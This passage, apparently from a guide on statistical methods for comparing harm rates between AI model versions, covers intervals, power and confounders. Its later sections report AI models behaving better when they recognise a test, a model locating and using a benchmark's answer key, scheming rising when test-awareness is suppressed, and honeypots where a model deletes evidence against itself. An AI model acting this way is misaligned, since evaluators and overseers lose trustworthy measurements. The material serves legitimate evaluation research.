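Suppose that the 1,000 prompts came from 100 templates with 10 variants each, and that the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.3 within a template. With *m* variants per template and a within-template correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

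1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, from 0.87 to 1.68 points, and the interval becomes 0.9 to 7.5 points. The test is about as informative as one with 270 independent prompts.

An evaluator who has the results for each prompt doesn't need to assume a correlation. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the products of deviations from the average for every pair of prompts in the same group, so it accounts for whatever correlation the data contain. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). An evaluator can also use a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result, thousands of times over. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, bases its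 intervals on 2,000 such resamples of prompt families.

These corrections become unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark built on templates. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.65 points. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, it was 9.24 points, but the ordinary 95% intervals were no wider, and only 51% of them contained the true score. A cluster bootstrap raised this to 85%. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two code repositories in a benchmark of software tasks, 53% of the cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true score.

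Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With this correction, between 93% and 98% of intervals contained the true score on the concentrated maths sets. The correction worked less well for a score that counted success in any of 16 attempts, where the share fell as low as 76%. Safety evaluators who report "at least one harmful response in *K* attempts" may have the same problem.

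The within-template correlation in Qiu's maths data was about 0.74, much higher than the 0.3 assumed above. The 0.74 figure is for one model's scores. The correlation of differences between two versions could be lower, because pairing removes the part of a template's difficulty that both versions share. If the correlation of differences were 0.74 in the running example, the interval would run from −0.5 to 8.9 points and would no longer exclude zero.

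### Several responses to each prompt

A model may respond harmfully to a prompt on one run and refuse on the next. Running each prompt several times and averaging reduces this source of uncertainty but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. With *n* independent prompts and *K* responses per prompt from each version, Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is:

(ω² + σ²(A)/*K* + σ²(B)/*K*) / *n*

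Here ω² measures how much the true difference varies from prompt to prompt, and the σ² terms measure how much each version's responses vary on a given prompt. Increasing *K* reduces only the contribution of the σ² terms, while increasing *n* reduces the contribution of every term.

Whether ω² belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST summarises in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. For harm rates, this is the distinction between "B fails less often on these prompts" and "B would fail less often on prompts of this kind".

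One response per prompt isn't enough to tell how much of the variance comes from each source. For the running example, the table assumes that each source contributes equally and that the prompts are independent.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error for these prompts | Standard error for prompts of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.62 points | 0.87 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.20 points | 1.96 points |
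| 1,000 | 10 | 0.20 points | 0.65 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.20 points | 0.28 points |

The last three designs all use 10,000 responses from each version, so their estimates are equally precise for the prompts they test. But for prompts of this kind in general, testing 100 prompts with 100 responses each is less precise than the original test. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error can't fall below 0.62 points, even with unlimited responses.

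A common error is to treat repeated responses to the same prompts as independent observations, which makes the interval around the difference far too narrow. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) avoids this in a safety test that collected about 240 responses from each model to each of ten prompts. Its pooled comparison uses the ten differences in rate, one per prompt, because "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations".

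Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. Miller points out that it changes the behaviour under study and can turn randomness within prompts into variation between prompts, which rerunning cannot remove. Responses can still vary at a temperature of zero because of factors such as how the provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that includes the UK and the US.

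### Absolute and relative change

The fall from 12.0% to 7.8% is 4.2 percentage points in absolute terms and 35% in relative terms (4.2/12.0). The relative figure needs its own interval, because dividing the ends of the absolute interval by 12.0% would treat A's rate as if it were known exactly.

The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates, which is 78/120 = 0.65. For paired data, its standard error is:

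√[prompts where the versions differ / (A's failures × B's failures)] = √[78 / (120 × 78)] = 0.091

(The versions differ on 78 prompts, coincidentally the same as B's number of failures.) Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the log ratio and converting back gives ratios of 0.54 to 0.78, or a relative fall of about 22% to 46%.

A relative figure alone doesn't show how common the harm is. A fall from 2 failures in 10,000 responses to 1 is a 50% reduction, and so is a fall from 40% to 20%. A relative figure can also make very weak evidence look impressive. If A fails on 2 of 1,000 prompts and B fails on only one of those two, the reduction is again 50%, but the formula above gives an interval from an 88% fall to a doubling, and even that is only a rough guide with counts this small.

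An absolute figure alone can instead make an important change look negligible. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, a fall of 0.01 percentage points would mean 1,000 fewer harmful responses daily. Absolute changes also depend heavily on how the evaluator chose the prompts. Suppose only one real message in 10,000 resembles the test prompts and B's improvement carries over fully to those messages. The 4.2-point fall then becomes about four fewer harmful responses per million messages, while the relative fall on those messages is still 35%.

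The relative change also depends on which outcome the report counts. Harmful responses fell by 35%, but other responses rose from 88.0% to 92.2%, a relative increase of less than 5%. Readers can work out any of these figures if a report gives both harm rates and the number of prompts.

### Small tests and rare harms

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. Specialised safety tests may have too few prompts for this approximation to work well. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 artificial datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

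Even with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval both performed well. The Clopper–Pearson interval is reliable but usually wider than necessary. In small tests that compared two models on the same questions, or whose questions came in groups, only Bayesian methods designed for that structure came close to the intended 95%.

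For rare harms, the number of failures matters as much as the number of prompts. Bowyer and colleagues note that the ordinary interval can extend below zero, which is impossible for a rate. With 1,000 prompts, this happens with one to three failures. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width even though the true rate is still uncertain. The table shows what each method gives for 0 harmful responses in 300 independent trials.

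| Method | 95% interval for the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.2% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.01% to 1.2% |

A model with 0 failures in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because at that rate the probability of 300 safe responses in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That probability is low, but not low enough to rule out a 1% rate. In general, zero failures in *n* trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*. (The limits in the table are slightly higher because they allow 2.5%, not 5%, for error at the upper end.) To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

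Comparisons need the same caution. If version A fails on 3 of 300 prompts and version B fails on none, someone could truthfully report a 100% reduction in failures on the test. But if the versions were equally likely to fail, all three failures would belong to the same version a quarter of the time. When all the changes are in the same direction, an exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value below 0.05 only if the result changes on at least six prompts.

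### Planning the size of the test

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Evaluators conventionally aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level. The smallest true difference that meets this standard is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power).

In the running example, that is 2.4 points if the prompts are independent. With 100 templates and a within-template correlation of 0.3, it is 4.7 points, which is more than the observed difference. A team that knew this in advance might have spent its money on more templates instead of ten variants of each.

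Miller rearranges the calculation to give the number of independent prompts needed to detect a difference δ:

*n* = 2.8² × (ω² + σ²(A)/*K* + σ²(B)/*K*) / δ²

Halving δ therefore requires four times as many prompts. With the variance in the running example, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,500 prompts. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, a test has only 198 questions, and sampling 10 responses per question instead of 1 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The extra responses help there because response noise makes up most of the variance.

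Detecting a change in a rare harm takes many more prompts. If the rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1% and the two versions' failures are unrelated, detecting the drop with 80% power takes over 20,000 prompts. The number is lower if B mostly fixes A's failures without adding new ones, since the versions then differ on fewer prompts. NAAIMES recommends using power analysis to choose the number of test items where possible.

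### Testing many categories

Safety reports often divide results into categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. If there is no true difference in any of 20 categories and the evaluator tests each independently at the 5% level, the probability of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that highlights only the significant results would mislead readers even if its calculations were correct.

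The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* compares three models in pairs on ten prompts, which makes 30 tests, and states that it did not correct for this. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. One of the differences, 4.1% against 9.3%, has a *p*-value of 0.016, so it would no longer count as significant. Others, such as 4.1% against 70.7%, have *p*-values so small that they would remain significant under any reasonable correction.

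The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm but misses more real differences. Limiting the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings instead suits a developer looking for categories to investigate further. For a public claim, it is simpler to name one main comparison before running the test and label the rest as exploratory. NAAIMES describes such preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before collecting data, as best practice.

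No correction can make the estimates more precise than the data allow. If the 1,000 prompts in the running example were divided equally among 20 categories, each category would have 50 prompts and a standard error of about 3.9 points, so an average improvement of 4.2 points would usually not be significant in any single category. If only the fraud result were significant, that would not show that the dataset works for fraud but not for weapons. That conclusion requires testing the difference between the two improvements.

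The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* instead uses a hierarchical model that estimates all the categories together. The model pulls each category's result towards the overall average, most strongly when the category has little data. This makes extreme results from small categories less extreme, so they cause fewer false alarms. The Institute says the method can compare many models or benchmarks "without requiring statistical adjustments".

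This adjustment can hide a real difference in one category. Suppose B fails on three more prompts than A in a category of 50, a rise of 6 points, while the overall failure rate falls by 4.2 points. If the model is set up with true effects that typically vary between categories by about 2 points, its estimate for this category is a fall of about 2 points. Three prompts are weak evidence, so the adjustment is reasonable on average. But if the category is help with biological weapons, readers should also see the raw counts, and the evaluator should probably run more prompts.

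### Showing that two versions are equally safe

A difference between two versions may be non-significant only because the test was too small, so it is not evidence that they are equally safe. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* reports harmful response rates of 0.0% and 0.8% for two models on one prompt about a former client's credentials, with a *p*-value of 0.499. With about 240 responses per model, a 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.9 to +3.0 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both equal rates and a gap of 3 points.

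To support a claim of equal safety, the evaluator needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference small enough not to matter. The evaluator sets the margin before seeing the results, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Evaluators usually use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one in each direction. Drug regulators use the same approach to decide whether a generic medicine is equivalent to the original.

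Suppose a developer wants to claim that B achieved its lower harm rate without refusing more harmless requests. The developer sets an equivalence margin of 2 points and tests A and B on 400 harmless prompts. A refuses 20 and B refuses 26, with 12 refused by both. The increase is 1.5 points, and its 90% interval, −0.4 to +3.4, extends well past the margin, so the test has not shown equivalence. The 95% interval, −0.8 to +3.8, includes zero, but it would be careless to report "no significant increase in refusals" on that basis.

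If a larger test with 4,000 prompts found an increase of 0.2 points, and the versions again differed on 5.5% of prompts, the 90% interval would run from −0.4 to +0.8 points, which would support the claim. A developer who only needs to show that B is not much worse can ignore the lower end of the interval. This approach is called non-inferiority testing.

Margins are also useful for claims of improvement. If the developer had decided beforehand that only a fall of at least 2 points would justify the cost of upgrading, the paired interval of 2.5 to 5.9 would meet that standard. The interval that allows for templates, 0.9 to 7.5, shows an improvement but not necessarily one that large.

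The margin depends on how bad the harm is and how often the situation arises, so statistics can't determine it. A two-point margin might be acceptable for unnecessary refusals but far too wide for instructions on making a weapon. A margin chosen after the results are known has little value, because it can be made wide enough to include almost any difference.

### Frequentist and Bayesian intervals

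Most of the intervals above are frequentist. Frequentist methods take the true difference as fixed, and if their assumptions hold, the intervals they produce contain it a stated share of the time. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst considers plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The resulting 95% credible interval contains the true difference with 95% probability if one accepts the prior and the model.

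For a test as large as the running example, the choice makes almost no difference. A Bayesian analysis of the four counts (60, 60, 18 and 862) with a uniform prior also gives an interval of about 2.5 to 5.9 points.

The Bayesian approach has clearer advantages in small or complicated tests. It can give the probability that B's harm rate is lower than A's, which many decision-makers want to know and a *p*-value does not provide. It also extends more easily to grouped prompts. Bowyer and colleagues provide short pieces of code for these analyses, which they argue take little more effort than the ordinary formulas.

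The main objection is that a developer who is confident in a new safety dataset could choose a prior that favours an improvement, and with few data the result would partly reflect that confidence. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors to avoid this, but a uniform prior is not neutral for rare harms, because it treats a harm rate between 50% and 60% as ten times as likely as one between 0% and 1%. After 0 failures in 300 trials, it gives a posterior mean of about 1 in 300, which may be far too high for a harm that almost never occurs.

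Their main simulations also drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which gave it an advantage. When they repeated the tests with models expected to do very well or very badly, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones. An evaluator can address the remaining doubt by reporting results under two or three priors.

Mixed models, which can be frequentist or Bayesian, estimate a separate difficulty for each prompt. NIST tested them on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that they often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data, some of which an analyst can check. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses a mixed model to compare harm across eight model releases, based on 82,256 human ratings of responses to the same set of adversarial prompts.

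Official guidance does not specify which method to use. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report uncertainty and accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. Its document mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, so it offers little direct help in deciding whether a fall in harm rate is convincing. Miller's paired interval is easy to calculate and check for a large test with independent prompts, but the Bayesian methods are better supported by evidence for a small test or one with few templates.

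### Sources of error outside the interval

All of these intervals describe uncertainty from sampling prompts and responses. They don't include the judge's systematic errors, which can change the size of the gap no matter how many prompts are used. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had two judges score the same 1,448 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response was written under an instruction to use English and the other under an instruction to use the language of a web page. The harm rate was higher under the page-language instruction, by 7.1 points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 5.4 points with GPT-5.5.

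The intervals also assume that the prompts are a fair sample of the collection the claim is about. A test on only the 120 prompts that A had failed would break this assumption. It would give an apparent reduction of 50%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 59%, which excludes the 35% reduction on the full set.

Finally, the intervals apply only to the particular models the evaluator tested. Retraining B with the same recipe but a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model with its own harm rate. The 2.5-to-5.9-point interval doesn't include that variation, and testing the same two models on more prompts wouldn't measure it.

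## Other explanations for a fall between versions

Suppose the evaluator has measured both versions the same way and the interval for the difference excludes zero. B fails less often than A on these prompts, and the developer would like to credit the new safety dataset, but several other explanations would predict the same fall. To choose between the explanations, an evaluator has to look for a result that one predicts and the others don't.

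The list of possible explanations should cover every change between A and B, including those not made to improve safety. It should also cover ways B could do well on the test without being less harmful to its users.

| Explanation for the fall | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
| The safety dataset | The fall is largest on topics that the dataset covers |
| The longer reinforcement-learning stage | The fall is about as large on topics that the dataset leaves out |
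| A new system prompt or filter | The fall shrinks when the evaluator removes it |
| Greater general capability | Models as capable as B, but without the dataset, have similar harm rates |
| Test prompts in the training data | The fall is smaller on newly written prompts |
| More refusals of every kind | B also refuses more harmless requests |
| Evaluation recognition | The fall shrinks when the same requests look like ordinary use |

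These predictions are only tendencies. A dataset about fraud might also make a model more careful about weapons, so an even fall across topics wouldn't rule out the dataset as a cause. Several explanations can be true at once, each accounting for part of the 4.2 points.

### Changes that arrive together

The running example has only two changes, but real releases usually have more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response rose from 98.22% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 99.29% for the new model, so the harm rate fell from 1.78% to 0.71%. Anthropic had built a new safety training pipeline, with changes to the specifications, data and algorithms, and the new model was also more capable generally. Anthropic reports that the improvement is statistically significant, but this doesn't show how much each change contributed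 to it.

Some parts of the bundle, such as system prompts and filters, are easy to separate after release because they sit outside the model. An evaluator with enough access can run the same model with and without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with using no system prompt.

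A system prompt can also hide a regression from training. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to users talking about suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed them by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and planned to work on them in training for later models. Someone who compared only the finished products could easily conclude that training had gone better than it had.

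Researchers can't switch off a new base model, dataset or reinforcement-learning stage in this way, because their effects are mixed together in the model's weights, so separating them requires new training runs.

### General capability

A more capable model may be better at working out what a request is for, or at applying its developer's rules, so its harm rate could fall without any new safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how far this could explain progress on safety benchmarks. Their title is a word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They proceeded as follows:

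1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
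3. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree.

Some of their results follow.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
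| MT-Bench | Writes responses that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that could help with weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability too closely. The choice of metric could matter as much as the topic. Among measures of how well models judge their own certainty, the common Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration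 error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

The running example most resembles the jailbreak tests, where all three correlations were negative (−28.4% to −42.8%). The more capable models in those tests tended to be slightly easier to jailbreak, so capability is not an obvious explanation for B's fall. But the result may not hold for models released after 2024, when those tested were current. The correlations are also confounded, since the more capable models came from different developers and had different safety training.

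Anthropic's more recent results give mixed support to the capability explanation. In June 2026, the company reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but fell short of the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models, as the explanation would predict. A month later, Opus 5 had the company's best scores on an automated audit of behaviour, ahead of Mythos 5, although Anthropic did not consider it more capable overall than Fable 5. So the models rank differently by capability than by alignment score. These models differ in too many other ways for either comparison to isolate the effect of capability.

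Greater capability can also increase risk. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks its skill at them probably comes from general capability gains. A lower harm rate on refusal prompts therefore doesn't show that a version would do less damage when a refusal fails.

### Leaked prompts and extra refusals

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people also publish test sets, so test prompts can end up in training data without anyone intending it. If B's training data included the test prompts, B may have learned how to respond to those prompts in particular.

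A leak should lower the harm rate more on public prompts than on new ones. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 prompts were public before the developer trained B, and the evaluator wrote the other 600 afterwards. A fails on 12.0% of each set. B fails on 12 of the public prompts (3.0%) and 66 of the new ones (11.0%). B still has 78 failures in total, but its rate on new prompts is only 1 percentage point lower than A's. Because A's rates on the two sets are equal, it is less likely that B did better on the public prompts because they were easier. Training on scenarios that resemble the test is harder to detect, because new prompts of the same kind would also resemble the training scenarios.

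A model can also find the answers during the test itself. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. The model guessed from the questions' unusual form that it was taking BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it. Removing test prompts from the training data would not have prevented this.

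Extra refusals are an easier explanation to check. If B were just A with a fault that made it refuse 35% of all messages at random, its harmful responses would fall from 120 to 78, as observed. But it would also refuse about 153 of the 400 harmless prompts used earlier to compare refusals. A refused 20 of those prompts and B refused 26, which is equivalent to randomly refusing about 1.6% of the prompts that A didn't refuse. Random refusals at that rate would prevent only about two of A's 120 harmful responses.

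Over-refusal tends to affect harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about handling weapons safely, so an evaluator should include many of these in the test set. On such a set, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.02% of requests and Sonnet 4 refused 0.15%, a difference within the margin of error. Sonnet 4.5's lower harm rate therefore doesn't seem to come from refusing more of everything. Anthropic ran this test without the safety classifiers that screen messages in the finished product, so users may see more refusals.

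A report should give the refusal rate on harmless requests next to the harm rate, even when over-refusal can't explain the fall. Most real requests are harmless, so a small increase in mistaken refusals can affect many more people than the harmful responses it prevents.

### Evaluation recognition

A test often contains signs that it is a test. A simulated user may reverse an opinion in a way that no real person would, or a folder of company emails may make an opportunity for fraud a little too obvious. If a model behaves better because it treats such an input as a test, its harm rate in the test will be lower than in ordinary use. Anthropic notes that recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so the better behaviour doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone.

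Models' written remarks are the easiest evidence of test recognition to collect. In about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model refused or objected because it suspected a test. When the UK AI Security Institute ran its own scenarios on an early snapshot of the model, the snapshot made unprompted remarks about being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this recognition partly caused the snapshot's low rate of deception.

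A model that comments on being tested more often doesn't necessarily recognise more tests. When the Institute asked the models directly to classify situations as tests or real use, the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot did about as well as earlier models. The earlier models may have recognised just as many tests without commenting on them. In the running example, B could mention tests far more often than A even if recognition had lowered both harm rates by the same amount.

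Researchers also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found such signs on about 26% of problems in a software benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These figures suggest that written remarks miss many cases. They don't show whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, because Anthropic did not measure that alongside these figures.

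Measures can disagree about which version recognises more. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more written recognition in that model than in recent predecessors, while data from its auditing tool Petri suggested less. Anthropic seemed confident the Petri result was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates recognition, partly because monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down.

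### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a measure of how much behaviour changes between tests and use. An evaluator gives a model the same tasks in two kinds of context, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. If P(test) and P(use) are the rates of some behaviour in each, the Evaluation Differential (ED) is:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

A negative ED for a harmful behaviour means the model behaves better when the context looks like a test. The definition doesn't depend on why this happens, so an evaluator can measure ED without deciding whether the model "knows" anything. The scoring must be equally strict in both contexts, or the judge's errors will be included in the ED.

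They also prove that an average score does not determine the ED. Suppose three models are each given a mixture of contexts, half of which look like tests and half like ordinary use. The first model misbehaves in every test-like context and never in ordinary use, the second misbehaves half the time in both, and the third never misbehaves in test-like contexts and always does in ordinary use. All three average 50%, but their EDs are 100, 0 and −100 points. More runs would only make the 50% more precise, so this is an identification problem in Manski's sense. If every context in a safety test looks like a test, the problem is even worse than in the proof, because the results contain no information about P(use).

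In their worked example, a developer claims that a model schemes (covertly pursues its own aims) in no more than 10% of cases in use. A test finds a rate of 5%, which seems to support the claim. But if other evidence puts the ED at about −20 points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The −20 is an assumption for illustration, and the 5% result doesn't make it likely. The result is also compatible with an ED of zero, which would make the claim true.

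This problem affects some conclusions from a test more than others. A harmful response in a test still shows that the model can produce one, but a claim about how often it does so in use needs some evidence about the ED.

To compare two versions, we need the ED of each:

fall in use = fall in test − (ED of A − ED of B)

If A and B have the same ED, recognition doesn't distort the difference between them, even if it makes both look safer than they are. Suppose an evaluator rewrites the 1,000 prompts to look like ordinary messages, and A now fails on 12.5% and B on 10.5%. A's ED is −0.5 points and B's is −2.7, so the fall in use is 4.2 − 2.2 = 2.0 points, less than half the fall in the test.

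Writing realistic counterparts is difficult. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that independent raters try to tell the two kinds of context apart, and that the evaluator remove suspicious cues one at a time to see which ones matter. Even if the raters fail, the model may respond to cues that people don't notice. Some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests, so they have no natural counterpart. Vishwarupe and colleagues also warn that a developer who decides alone what "ordinary use" looks like could choose a version that makes the model look better.

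### Why dropping recognised tests is not enough

Removing the runs in which the model recognised the test and calculating the harm rate on the rest can be misleading. Suppose B recognises 30% of the prompts as tests and never fails on those, while A recognises none. All 78 of B's failures then come from the other 700 prompts, so its harm rate on them is 11.1%. This is close to A's overall rate of 12.0%, so the improvement seems to have almost disappeared.

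But the 300 prompts that B recognised may not be like the other 700. Some may be so crude that any version would refuse them, and others may be elaborate prompts that drew harmful responses from A unusually often. To compare the versions fairly on the other 700, we need A's harm rate on those prompts, which we can't work out from the totals of 120 and 78. All three cases below fit the test results.

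| A's failures on the 300 recognised prompts | A's rate on the other 700 | B's rate on the other 700 | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.7% | 11.1% | Fall of 4.6 points |
| 36 | 12.0% | 11.1% | Fall of 0.9 points |
| 60 | 8.6% | 11.1% | Rise of 2.6 points |

An evaluator with results for every prompt can find out which row is correct, and therefore the change on prompts that B didn't recognise. But the evaluator can't tell from these data what B would have done on the other 300 if it hadn't recognised them. It might have failed on many, or refused every one for the same reasons as before.

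The way evaluators detect recognition can also bias B's measured harm rate. A model often mentions its suspicions while explaining a refusal, so removing runs with such remarks would remove many of B's refusals and raise its harm rate in the remaining runs, even if recognition had no effect on its behaviour. Runs in which B recognised the test without saying so would stay in the sample and make B look safer.

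In Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, the model's remarks about being tested were especially common in scenarios that were unusual or implausible by design, so the prompts it recognises as tests seem to differ from the rest. To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers have to change whether the model recognises a test while keeping the prompts the same.

### Experiments that change recognition directly

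According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model trained against scheming behaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Recognising the test therefore affected the measured rate of covert behaviour. The experiment doesn't show the rate in ordinary use, though, because a test with that reasoning suppressed still differs from ordinary use in many other ways.

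For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers intervened on the model's internal activity instead. They started with 14 directions in that activity that they suspected were related to recognising tests. Ten were features that an automated method had found, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made the other four by taking the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting sentences, such as "The following is a real scenario" and "The following is a fictional scenario". While the model responded to a test, they pushed its activity away from one of these directions at a time.

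The main test consisted of 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence against itself during a maintenance window when nothing will record the deletion. Without any intervention, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

Steering Sonnet 4.5 against any of the 14 directions made it mention tests significantly less often. For most directions, misconduct stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. As a control, steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced these mentions by less and caused no misconduct. So disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase in misconduct.

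On a pessimistic reading, recognition accounts for most of the improvement on this test. The rate fell from 11% to zero between versions, but the strongest intervention brought it back up to 8–9%. That leaves an improvement of 2 or 3 points, which is too small to detect reliably with 100 scenarios. However, 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so chance has probably inflated it, and most of the interventions left a much larger improvement.

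Results on other tests give more support to the view that some of the improvement is real:

- On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing every time and never misbehaved. The interventions raised misconduct to a few per cent at most, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%.
- On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing only 10% of the time. Misconduct stayed at zero under every intervention.
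- In longer conversations with an automated auditor, several interventions increased concerning behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions. None raised it above the levels of Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the interventions, and under some of them it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that part of the improvement during training probably came from the model recognizing tests, and that the model also improved in ways that didn't depend on this.

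The method could bias the result in either direction. The interventions may have damaged the model's reasoning. In one example, the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves naturally. The directions may also have carried some information about ethics as well as testing, although Anthropic thinks this unlikely given their content. Either problem would make the experiment exaggerate the role of recognition. The experiment would understate that role if the interventions left some recognition in place. Anthropic also examined 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot without intervening and found that the activity of four of the features predicted misconduct only weakly.

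Anthropic expects that the increase in recognition is related to its safety training, which had expanded to cover behaviours similar to some in the tests. This complicates the list of explanations at the start of this section. If B's new dataset taught it to recognise tests, the dataset did cause the fall in the test, and a perfectly controlled training experiment would confirm it, but the fall would not carry over to B's users.

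#### Later models

Anthropic has repeated these experiments on later models, with varying results. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that inhibiting that model's recognition of tests modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. The post also predicts that future Opus models will get better at distinguishing tests from real use but mention it less, which would make their written remarks an even poorer measure of whether they recognize a test.

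*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar increase in cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with recognition inhibited, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention. This is better evidence than the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots that some improvement remains. The comparison is also slightly conservative, because the older models kept whatever benefit they got from recognition.

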